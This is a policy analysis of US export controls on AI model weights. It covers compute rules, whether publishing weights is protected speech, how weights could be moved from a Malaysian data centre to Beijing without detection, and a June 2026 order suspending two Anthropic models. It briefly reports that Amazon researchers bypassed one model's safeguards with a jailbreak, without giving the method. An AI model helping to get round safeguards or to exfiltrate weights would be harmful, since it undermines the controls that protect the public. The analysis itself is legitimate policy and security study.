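Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He thinks export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints, where a government can still block something people need.

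For a Chinese lab training abroad, the chips are the obvious thing to control. Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence based on who rents the chips, regardless of what the customer later does with the weights. A lab that cannot get enough computing power to train a model will not have weights to publish.

The disadvantage is that BIS has to act before it knows what the lab will produce. It may block a harmless model along with a dangerous one, and it can do nothing about models that already exist. In August 2026, Just Security published a broader objection, arguing that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI when open releases and shared improvements come from so many countries. That is a reasonable doubt about the long run, but BIS might still consider a delay worthwhile, particularly if companies used it to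 fix the vulnerabilities that a new model could exploit.

Gomes wants a different kind of hardware control, using chips that can prove what they are running or block large jobs that lack approval. In principle this would also help after publication, because someone who downloads a very large model still needs chips to run it. He acknowledges difficulties with chips already in use, the number of machines to check, and civil liberties. Chips already in China would not have the new features, and Chinese chipmakers would have little reason to add them.

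The government could also order Hugging Face to take down a model, or stop American cloud companies from offering it. Neither step would do much to keep the weights out of China. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, and developers there can use mirrors or ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site. But if the lab publishes to win customers abroad, losing its main American distributors would make publishing less attractive.

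The US could also punish the developer. After Moonshot announced K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". The Entity List limits what a company can receive from others, so it doesn't stop a company from giving its own weights away. BIS put Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, on the list in January 2025, and the company was still publishing leading models in 2026. Sanctions could go further by barring Americans from dealing with a lab. But the statute behind most US sanctions exempts "information or informational materials", and it is unclear whether weights qualify.

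Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also objects to these measures because, by the government's own account, the misconduct involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not open weights. Penalties for that conduct may be justified, but they would apply whether or not a lab published its model, so a lab could still avoid a weight control by publishing.

### Would US speech law protect publication?

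A licence requirement for publishing weights would probably be challenged in court, and the closest precedents are encryption cases from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. It held that the code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

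Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but said an electronic version might need a licence. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that courts should consider what the code does and the government's interest in national security. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid.

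Both rulings concerned source code, which people can read. People can't learn a developer's ideas by reading a trillion numbers, so weights look more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit panel took no position. On the other hand, researchers share weights so that others can study and build on their work. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that companies exercise a form of editorial control when they choose training data, objectives and safeguards. He uses this argument to defend a model's outputs, and a court would have to go further to protect the weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines the same uncertainty, which no US court has settled.

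Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that the government should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them. This seems prudent, because if a court later decided that weights were speech, it might strike down a system without those protections just when the government wanted to use it.

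In earlier prior restraint cases, the Supreme Court has required officials to decide quickly, judges to review the decision promptly, and the government to go to court and prove its case. The Ninth Circuit panel faulted the encryption rules for having no firm deadline, no proper judicial review and too much official discretion. A weight control like the 2025 one would have similar weaknesses if BIS extended it to publication. Most foreign companies would face a presumption of denial, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. Cremean (2026) expects courts to uphold the agency's export decisions, but a case about speech would be harder for the government than one about chips.

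A Chinese lab operating in Malaysia would have no First Amendment rights of its own, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have none. BIS could therefore require the lab to get a licence before sending private weights to Beijing, and would run little risk of losing a speech case, since no American would be on either end of the transfer.

If BIS tried to stop the lab from publishing, Americans who wanted the weights could sue on their own behalf. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it, and Barthold relies on the right to receive ideas regardless of their source. They would first have to persuade a court that weights convey ideas. Even then they might lose on national security grounds, as TikTok and its users did in January 2025, when the Supreme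 Court upheld the law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the US.

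## Could anyone detect or stop a transfer?

If a Chinese developer copied its weights from a rented cluster to a server in Beijing, probably nobody outside the data centre would notice. The cloud provider might see that a lot of data had left, but usually couldn't tell what it was. The provider could prevent the transfer only by restricting what the customer does with the machines, and few customers would accept that unless the law required it.

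### How quickly the file moves

A model the size of Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The table shows how large its file is at three levels of precision, and how long each version takes to send at full speed.

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | About 12 hours | 75 minutes |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | About 6 hours | 37 minutes |
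| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | About 3 hours | 19 minutes |

Connections to and from China can be much slower. In the hard-drive case, sending the 80 terabytes of data online could have taken months. Three months would mean an average speed of about 80 megabits per second, and even at that speed the 8-bit file would take only a little over three days. The file would also fit on one 4-terabyte portable drive or a few smaller ones.

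Chips are far easier to track than weights. A server with eight of them weighs more than 100 kilograms and has a serial number. Under the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked some data centres how they could prove that their chips had stayed in the approved country. It suggested ping times, meaning the delay before a machine answers a signal from a secure server nearby. There is no similar measurement for weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the weights in Malaysia still doesn't know whether there is another copy in Beijing.

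### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows who signed the contract and who pays. According to Ansari, it already records chip-hours for billing and collects data on how the chips are connected, their power draw and their network traffic.

The useful record for detecting a transfer is the customer's outgoing traffic, and a low total is more informative than a high one. If a customer sent out only 200 gigabytes during the whole rental, a complete copy of the model above did not leave over the network, even at 4 bits per weight. If the customer sent out 10 terabytes, the provider learns very little, because a developer that keeps backups at a second site has an ordinary reason to send out far more data than the weights alone would require. Developers regularly save checkpoints during training so that they can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint can be several times larger than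 the finished weights because it also contains the values that the training program needs to resume.

Encryption hides the contents of this traffic, but the provider can still see how much data left, when, and which address it went to next. That address may belong to another cloud company in Singapore, and the provider cannot follow the data beyond it.

A provider could try to look at the files on its servers, but its contract will usually forbid this. Many customers also encrypt their storage with keys that the provider doesn't have, and some recent chips can hide a running program's memory from the machine's owner. Customers have legitimate reasons to want this protection, since their training methods and data are valuable and the provider may also serve their competitors. Encryption is therefore not a sign that a customer is planning an illegal export.

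Ansari describes rules, modelled on those for banks, that would require a provider to check a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. He also cites a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. A customer could avoid the warning by dividing its work among several providers, unless the providers shared their records.

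BIS imposed duties of this kind on data centres in China when it eased its licence policy for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips in January 2026. Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer must vet its customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also confirm that no banned user will get access, even after the sale. These duties concern who logs in, which a provider can check much more easily than the contents of a customer's outgoing files.

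A weight control could require compute providers to keep traffic records, or to report any large outgoing transfer by a customer that had trained a large model. Red flag 28 in the 2025 rule told providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to apply. It did not mention traffic. A reporting duty would produce a large number of reports about backups, and some of those backups might later go to China. It would still give investigators a dated record to start from.

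### The building, the host country and BIS

The company that rents out the chips may not run the building. When it wrote the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that separate companies might own the data centre, guard it, own the chips and manage cybersecurity. BIS required applicants for validated status to identify the other companies if the applicants couldn't vouch for everything themselves.

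An operator that only runs the building can see the electricity meter and the people who come in. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari. A cluster of 20,000 H200s would use nearly 200 times as much, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling and other equipment. The operator could tell from the meter that someone was running a very large job, but not whether it was AI training or a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. The meter also wouldn't reveal a transfer, because sending the finished file uses almost no electricity.

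The operator could do more about portable drives by banning storage devices from the server rooms and searching visitors on the way out, as some secure facilities do. The ban would have inconvenienced the engineers who flew to Malaysia to load data from drives. Neither measure would prevent a transfer over the network connection.

A host government could require such measures or make the transfer itself illegal. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 already covers the electronic transmission of listed technology, so the government could add model weights to the list without creating a new kind of control. In July 2025, it began requiring permits and 30 days' notice for exports of advanced American AI chips. Enforcing a similar requirement for weights would be much harder, because customs officers would have to look for an ordinary portable drive and telecommunications companies would see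 only encrypted traffic.

Malaysia might also see little reason to try. A tenant taking home its own files does Malaysia no obvious harm, and the data centres bring in investment. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatens consequences for host countries that tolerate evasion, which gives them a reason to cooperate. But BIS issued that threat to protect its controls on chips and computing, and would have to extend it to cover weights.

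BIS would depend heavily on records kept by others. Under the 2025 rule, validated data centres would have reported their chip inventories twice a year, kept records for five years and allowed on-site reviews. Those with authorisation for a single country would also have listed their customers. BIS would have learned a lot about who had and used the chips, but the reports would not have covered transfers of customers' files.

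Inspections in China would be harder still. BIS needs the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce to carry out end-use checks there, and the ministry has no interest in helping BIS find a Chinese company's own model. Intelligence agencies may sometimes learn of a transfer, but they are often reluctant to reveal evidence in court that would expose their methods.

### Encrypted transfers under the EAR

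Since 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security has not counted some encrypted transfers as exports. Its rule, § 734.18, exempts sending, taking or storing unclassified technology or software with end-to-end encryption, if the encryption meets a federal standard or is equally effective. The exemption can therefore cover an encrypted drive carried in a suitcase as well as an upload. Because the data stays encrypted from sender to recipient, a cloud company that stores or carries it cannot read it.

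The exemption lets businesses use ordinary cloud storage without needing a licence each time their files pass through a foreign server. It also requires that the sender not intentionally store the data in a Country Group D:5 country, according to Torres Trade Law's *End-to-End Encryption and a New Understanding of Technology and Software Export Controls*.

If the 2025 weight control had been in force and a Beijing lab had finished training a covered model in Malaysia, the lab could have stored an encrypted copy in Singapore under the exemption. But it would have needed a licence to store one in Beijing, however strong the encryption. BIS also requires anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the technology, to have the same authorisation they would need for the technology itself.

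Encryption therefore makes the provider's position more awkward, though it doesn't make the transfer to China legal. When a provider sees a large encrypted file leaving for Singapore, the customer may be entitled to send it. The illegal step may come weeks later on another company's network.

BIS could exclude model weights from the exemption, so that every transfer abroad would need a licence or an exception. This would make unexplained transfers more suspicious, but it would also remove one incentive to encrypt weights, and encryption is among the better protections against theft.

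### Security rules written with thieves in mind

The 2025 rule contained detailed measures to keep weights from leaving a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the most advanced American models to be stored abroad only under strict security. The measures applied to validated data centres and to anyone storing weights received under the exception for companies from the listed countries. They would have become compulsory in January 2026 if BIS had enforced the rule.

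Some requirements covered the building and its staff. The server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. An independent assessor had to certify the computer security every year. Former employees of the Chinese government or military could not have unescorted access, and people who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

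The Bureau of Industry and Security's measures specific to weights were more unusual. Covered weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. The data centre had to examine every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, and work out the rate of output each interface needed. It then had to monitor the output and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the interface had to be a narrow, well-defined one, such as an API.

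Limiting a connection to about 0.18 megabytes per second, less than many video calls use, would make copying the 2.8-terabyte model take six months. A thief who broke in through that connection would need uninterrupted access the whole time, which gives the owner a reasonable chance of noticing.

A popular chatbot produces more than 0.18 megabytes of output per second. At about four bytes per token, that rate is roughly 44,000 tokens per second, enough for about 900 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. A larger service would have to protect the weights by limiting what its interface allows. Its users can send a question and receive an answer, but they have no command for reading the weight files.

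These measures are a sensible way to protect a model from thieves, but they rely on the developer wanting them to work, so they don't suit a developer that wants to send the weights home. The permitted output rate depends on what the interface legitimately needs, and a company that rents servers for training legitimately needs to download its work. The company also has administrative control of the rented machines, so it would be responsible for limiting its own transfers. Dedicated devices keep other organisations away from the weights but leave the developer with full access. Vetting employees wouldn't help either, because everyone at a Beijing lab works for a Chinese company.

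The provider could instead enforce a limit from outside, using its own network equipment. If it capped a customer's total outgoing traffic at 0.18 megabytes per second and left incoming traffic unrestricted, the customer could still upload training data quickly and monitor a training run from Beijing, since progress reports are mostly text and numbers. The customer would have to give up off-site backups and couldn't offer the finished model to many users from the same cluster. It could still send out a 4-bit copy of the model in three months if the provider wasn't monitoring outgoing traffic.

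No competitive provider would voluntarily impose such a limit, because its customers would go elsewhere. A government would have to require every provider to impose it and then check the settings.

### Penalties and proof

The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each wilful violation. Without having to prove intent, BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. It can bar a company from taking part in US exports too. When BIS warned companies in May 2025 about using Huawei's AI chips, it listed imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges as possible penalties, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

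The higher civil penalty is based on the transaction's value, which isn't obvious when a lab moves its own model, because there is no buyer or price. BIS might use the cost of the training or the rental contract, but the lab would presumably dispute it.

The larger problem is collecting the fine. A Beijing lab with no American assets or staff could ignore it, and China would not extradite the lab's managers. A Malaysian provider that relies on American chips, customers or lenders is more vulnerable, and being added to the Entity List could ruin it within a few years.

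Adding a company to the Entity List also requires much less evidence than prosecuting it. Under § 744.11, the US government needs only reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It could list a lab or a provider without proving that a particular file went to China. The lab may be able to withstand being listed, as Z.ai has.

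To penalise the transfer itself, BIS would have to show that the model was covered, which the developer might dispute, and that a copy reached China. A service running on Chinese chips in China would be good evidence that some version of the model was there. The developer could reply that it had trained that version in China. Researchers can often tell from two sets of weights whether one was derived from the other, but they need access to both, and BIS would probably have neither.

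### What earlier enforcement achieved

The United States has controlled exports of software and technical data for decades and has penalized some companies for sending them abroad illegally. In 2021 the German software company SAP admitted that it and its partners had supplied American software, updates and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's partners knew were Iranian fronts. SAP had failed for years to block downloads from Iranian internet addresses, and the government learned of the violations when SAP reported them. SAP paid about $8 million in total.

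Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design software, faced much higher penalties. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over exports to a Chinese military university. The exports had begun a decade earlier, in 2015, the same year BIS put the university on the Entity List. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had used another name for the university, and prosecutors had an email in which a sales manager told colleagues to be careful about mentioning its real name.

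Individuals have gone to prison too. John Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced in 2009 to four years in prison for violating the separate law on arms exports. He had given two foreign graduate students access to technical data from an Air Force drone project and taken some of the data to China on a laptop.

These cases show that enforcement is possible when the defendant is in the United States or does a lot of business there. The prospect of a $140 million penalty probably makes other American software companies more careful. But the penalties came years after the exports, and a fine on the sender does not remove software from the recipient's computers. The known cases also do not show how many other transfers went unnoticed.

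A lab moving its own weights would leave less evidence than SAP or Cadence did. SAP and Cadence sold to separate organisations, so they left orders, payments and correspondence about who was buying. A few engineers may be the only people who know about a transfer within one company.

BIS's case against the hard-drive maker Seagate also involved physical goods and a separate buyer and seller. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling 7.4 million hard drives to Huawei in violation of a foreign direct product rule. The case shows BIS can enforce such a rule on foreign-made products, but BIS had a commercial record of the sales to work from.

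### Training logs and containment

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, a way to verify what a data centre is doing without trusting its customers. The data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run. A verifier repeats part of the declared work in another facility that both sides trust, and checks that the results match. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few hours remain for a large secret training run.

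For a weight control, such a register would help establish that a covered model existed, when the developer trained it and on which chips. It would not show where the files went afterwards. The register could include a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, which an investigator could compare with a copy found elsewhere. But an exact fingerprint matches only an unaltered file, so it would not identify a quantised copy.

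Containment addresses the transfer more directly. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre, and then monitoring it closely. They reason that an inspector can track how people use a model only if there are no copies elsewhere. They also discuss groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers but not the data that chips exchange when they train a model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the machines.

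They developed that design to prevent large training runs, but a slow outgoing connection would also delay the removal of weights. Training in a rented cluster needs fast connections among thousands of chips, so the limit would have to be at the edge of the whole cluster. An inspector would have to check that there was no second connection and that nobody carried out a drive.

Special hardware might eventually make it easier to prevent the use of transferred weights. Trusted execution environments, which some Nvidia chips already support, run only approved code and hide data from the machine's owner. If the weights could be decrypted only inside approved chips, a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. But the developer would have to train its model inside such a system from the start and never hold the key. Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by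 a well-resourced government.

These proposals are at different stages. Providers' billing records are ready to use, and Ansari rates identity checks on customers as near-term. Chips that reliably count their own operations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but its designers intended them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one design, a tamper-resistant processor added to existing chips. They thought developers could design and test it in less than two years, but expected most of the methods in their report to need years of research.

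They also assumed that governments would have strong political will and that the monitored countries would take part to some extent. A US weight control would have to work without China's cooperation. With Malaysia's cooperation alone, inspectors could inspect a data centre there, but they could not follow a copy of the weights to Beijing.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews are the least technical of the proposals and may be the most useful in the near term. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective and point out that both have strong precedents. A large training run involves engineers, contractors and data-centre staff, any of whom might report a transfer in return for money or protection. The hard-drive case became public because people involved in the company's preparations talked to reporters.

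## What did the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models show?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline about a day after officials received a warning about them. The government acted under export control law and did not need an entry on the control list. But the order went to an American company that held the weights and obeyed within hours. A Chinese lab with weights in a Malaysian data centre would be much harder to control this way.

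### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and had strong protections against helping cyberattackers. Mythos had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

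On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

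The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement also covered access by foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

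Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no details, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said publicly that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

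Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious this was. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later found that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. This is good evidence that the reported jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. It doesn't rule out a worse one, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a jailbreak that works broadly.

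Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day. Mythos was still available only to certain American organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed giving more partners access.

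By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard.

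These promises bound only Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, notes that the settlement guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal if the government did the same thing again.

### The powers behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export and takes effect without the usual rulemaking process. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

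Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The second is the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

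Neither ground mentions ECCN 4E091. That entry was still on the control list in June, but it covered model weights, not the use of a model over the internet, so it would not have achieved what Lutnick wanted.

The military-intelligence ground concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order required a licence for every foreign person in the world, including a Canadian accountant using Fable for spreadsheets. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

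Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the other ground in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications receive. That helps explain why Commerce used § 744.22, but it doesn't answer the members' question about emerging technologies.

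Mayer Brown suggests that in future cases BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer. That would take longer than a letter, but other companies could tell in advance whether their models were likely to need a licence.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, a server runs the model and returns an answer, while the weights stay on the server. If this kind of remote use isn't an export, a licence requirement for exporting the model does not apply to it, however dangerous the model may be.

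The law is clearer about the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export control law. However, a control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's staff but not its ordinary users.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog post, argues that ordinary use of Fable is probably not an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable sees its answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code.

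The 2009 advisory opinion on rented computing and two later ones, from 2011 and 2014, also count against the government. All three were still on BIS's website in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein add that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because it thought BIS needed more authority. This argument is weaker, since legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle doubts about whether an agency already has it.

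The government could reply that using a model lets a foreign developer copy some of its abilities through distillation. The Harvard post anticipates this argument by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much more practical at scale than reverse engineering, though it never transfers Fable's weights.

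A better argument for the government is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The EAR defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable gave someone abroad the code for a missile guidance system (an example from Just Security), that person would have received controlled information without access to the weights. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers some AI outputs for this reason.

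But most answers contain nothing of the kind. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed. The letter also named the models rather than any type of output, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify which controlled items the models would help people develop or use.

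Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for acting first. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and an advanced AI model has obvious civilian and military uses. If officials believe a jailbreak has made a model dangerous, they can suspend access immediately and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is a reasonable argument for speed, but it assumes the government has authority over access.

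The sceptics have the better argument about ordinary use under the existing rules, but no court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

BIS's November rule on remote access did not adopt the broader theory and still does not treat a customer's login as an export. That rule concerned computing power rather than finished models, so BIS could still make the June argument about another hosted model. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process for new models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and describes the review as backed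 by the threat of immediate export controls.

### The costs of cutting off foreign users

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Some had been using the models for cyber defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The government began restoring access to Mythos on 26 June, starting with American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so foreign partners had to wait longer.

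Defenders in the United States lost access too. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it took the best models away from people who find and fix software flaws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They cited no specific attack that the models would have prevented, and Anthropic's older models remained available, so it is hard to say how much security suffered in those two and a half weeks.

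The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own models, and Rozenshtein warned that some of them might be needed to fix the jailbreak. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) estimate that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born and conclude that such a ban excludes most of the labs' engineers. That conclusion probably overstates the number excluded, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rules do not cover.

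Competitors quickly used the order in their marketing. Z.ai promised customers access without borders when it released GLM-5.2 the next day. The city government of Rio de Janeiro then published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese lab, advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering leading capabilities without the risk of export controls.

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready when the order came. The announcements also don't show how many customers switched. Chinese open models had been gaining users since late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many companies' models, so the order did not start that trend, though it gave their developers a good sales argument.

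Most of these problems came from restricting use of the models. A control on the weights alone would have let a bank in London keep using Fable over the internet. The 2025 weight control also exempted permanent employees of American companies, so it would have spared most of Anthropic's foreign staff.

### The same letter to a Chinese developer

If a Beijing lab trained a powerful private model near Kuala Lumpur and planned to send the weights home, a BIS letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic would probably have no legal force. An "is informed" letter under § 744.22 adds a licence requirement to an item that is already subject to the EAR. Fable's weights were subject to the EAR because they were in the United States. Since BIS deleted the foreign direct product rule for weights in November, it has generally had no authority to impose such a requirement on a model that a Chinese company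 trains in Malaysia.

BIS could write a new rule to regain that authority, but it would still need to know about the model in time. Anthropic had publicly announced its models, and another American company had tested the safeguards and reported a problem. A lab that trains a model for its own use does not have to announce it. Even a public launch may come too late, as it would have with Kimi K3 if Moonshot trained the model in Thailand and served it from China.

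Anthropic's compliance was also easy to check, since anyone with an account could see that the models were unavailable. An order not to copy weights abroad would be much harder to check, whether it went to the Beijing lab or to Anthropic. The June order therefore tested whether the government could switch off a service, which is much easier than preventing someone from copying a file.

The government could also undo the June order once it was satisfied with the new safeguards, but it could not retrieve the copy if it acted too late against the Beijing lab.

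Anthropic had strong reasons to obey an order it considered mistaken. Its managers, offices and many of its customers were in the United States, and the letter threatened prosecution. A Beijing lab with no American business would have much less to fear. BIS could add the lab to the Entity List, but S&P Global reported in July that the agency had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

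The Malaysian data centre is a better target for a letter. Its chips are subject to the EAR, and it can lock the lab out of the servers as quickly as Anthropic switched off Fable. But this would keep the weights out of China only if it happened before the lab downloaded them. BIS would also have to be willing to disrupt the data centre's business. Its guidance of 31 May, issued less than two weeks before the letter to Anthropic, was less strict. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the guidance did not make data centres stop using chips that might have arrived without a required licence.

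## What would a weight control catch that a compute control misses?

For the rentals that journalists have reported, a weight control like the one of January 2025 would probably have caught nothing that the compute control of November 2026 misses, because the compute control applies at a much smaller scale. A weight control could still help where the compute control doesn't apply, such as when a Chinese company trains a model in a data centre inside the United States.

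### The same rentals under both rules

The compute control limits how much computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies (12,000,000 TPP), while the weight control depended on the total work that went into a model (10^26 operations). To compare them, one has to assume how long a customer trains and how efficiently. Dividing a chip's TPP by 16 gives its peak speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second. So for a 16-bit training run:

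operations = (TPP ÷ 16) × 10^12 × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

A customer at the compute threshold would perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. It would need about 514 million TPP, or 32,500 H100s, to perform 10^26 in the same time. For a 90-day run, the old weight control's threshold was therefore about 43 times as high as the compute control's is now.

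The table applies the same assumptions to the reported rentals. It treats INF Tech's Blackwell chips as B200s.

| Rental | TPP | Above the compute threshold? | Operations in 90 days | Above the weight threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hard-drive case, if the chips were A100s | 11.98 million | No, by about four chips | 2.3 × 10^24 | No |
| The hard-drive case, if the chips were H100s | 38 million | Yes | 7.4 × 10^24 | No |
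| INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia | 83 million | Yes | 1.6 × 10^25 | No |
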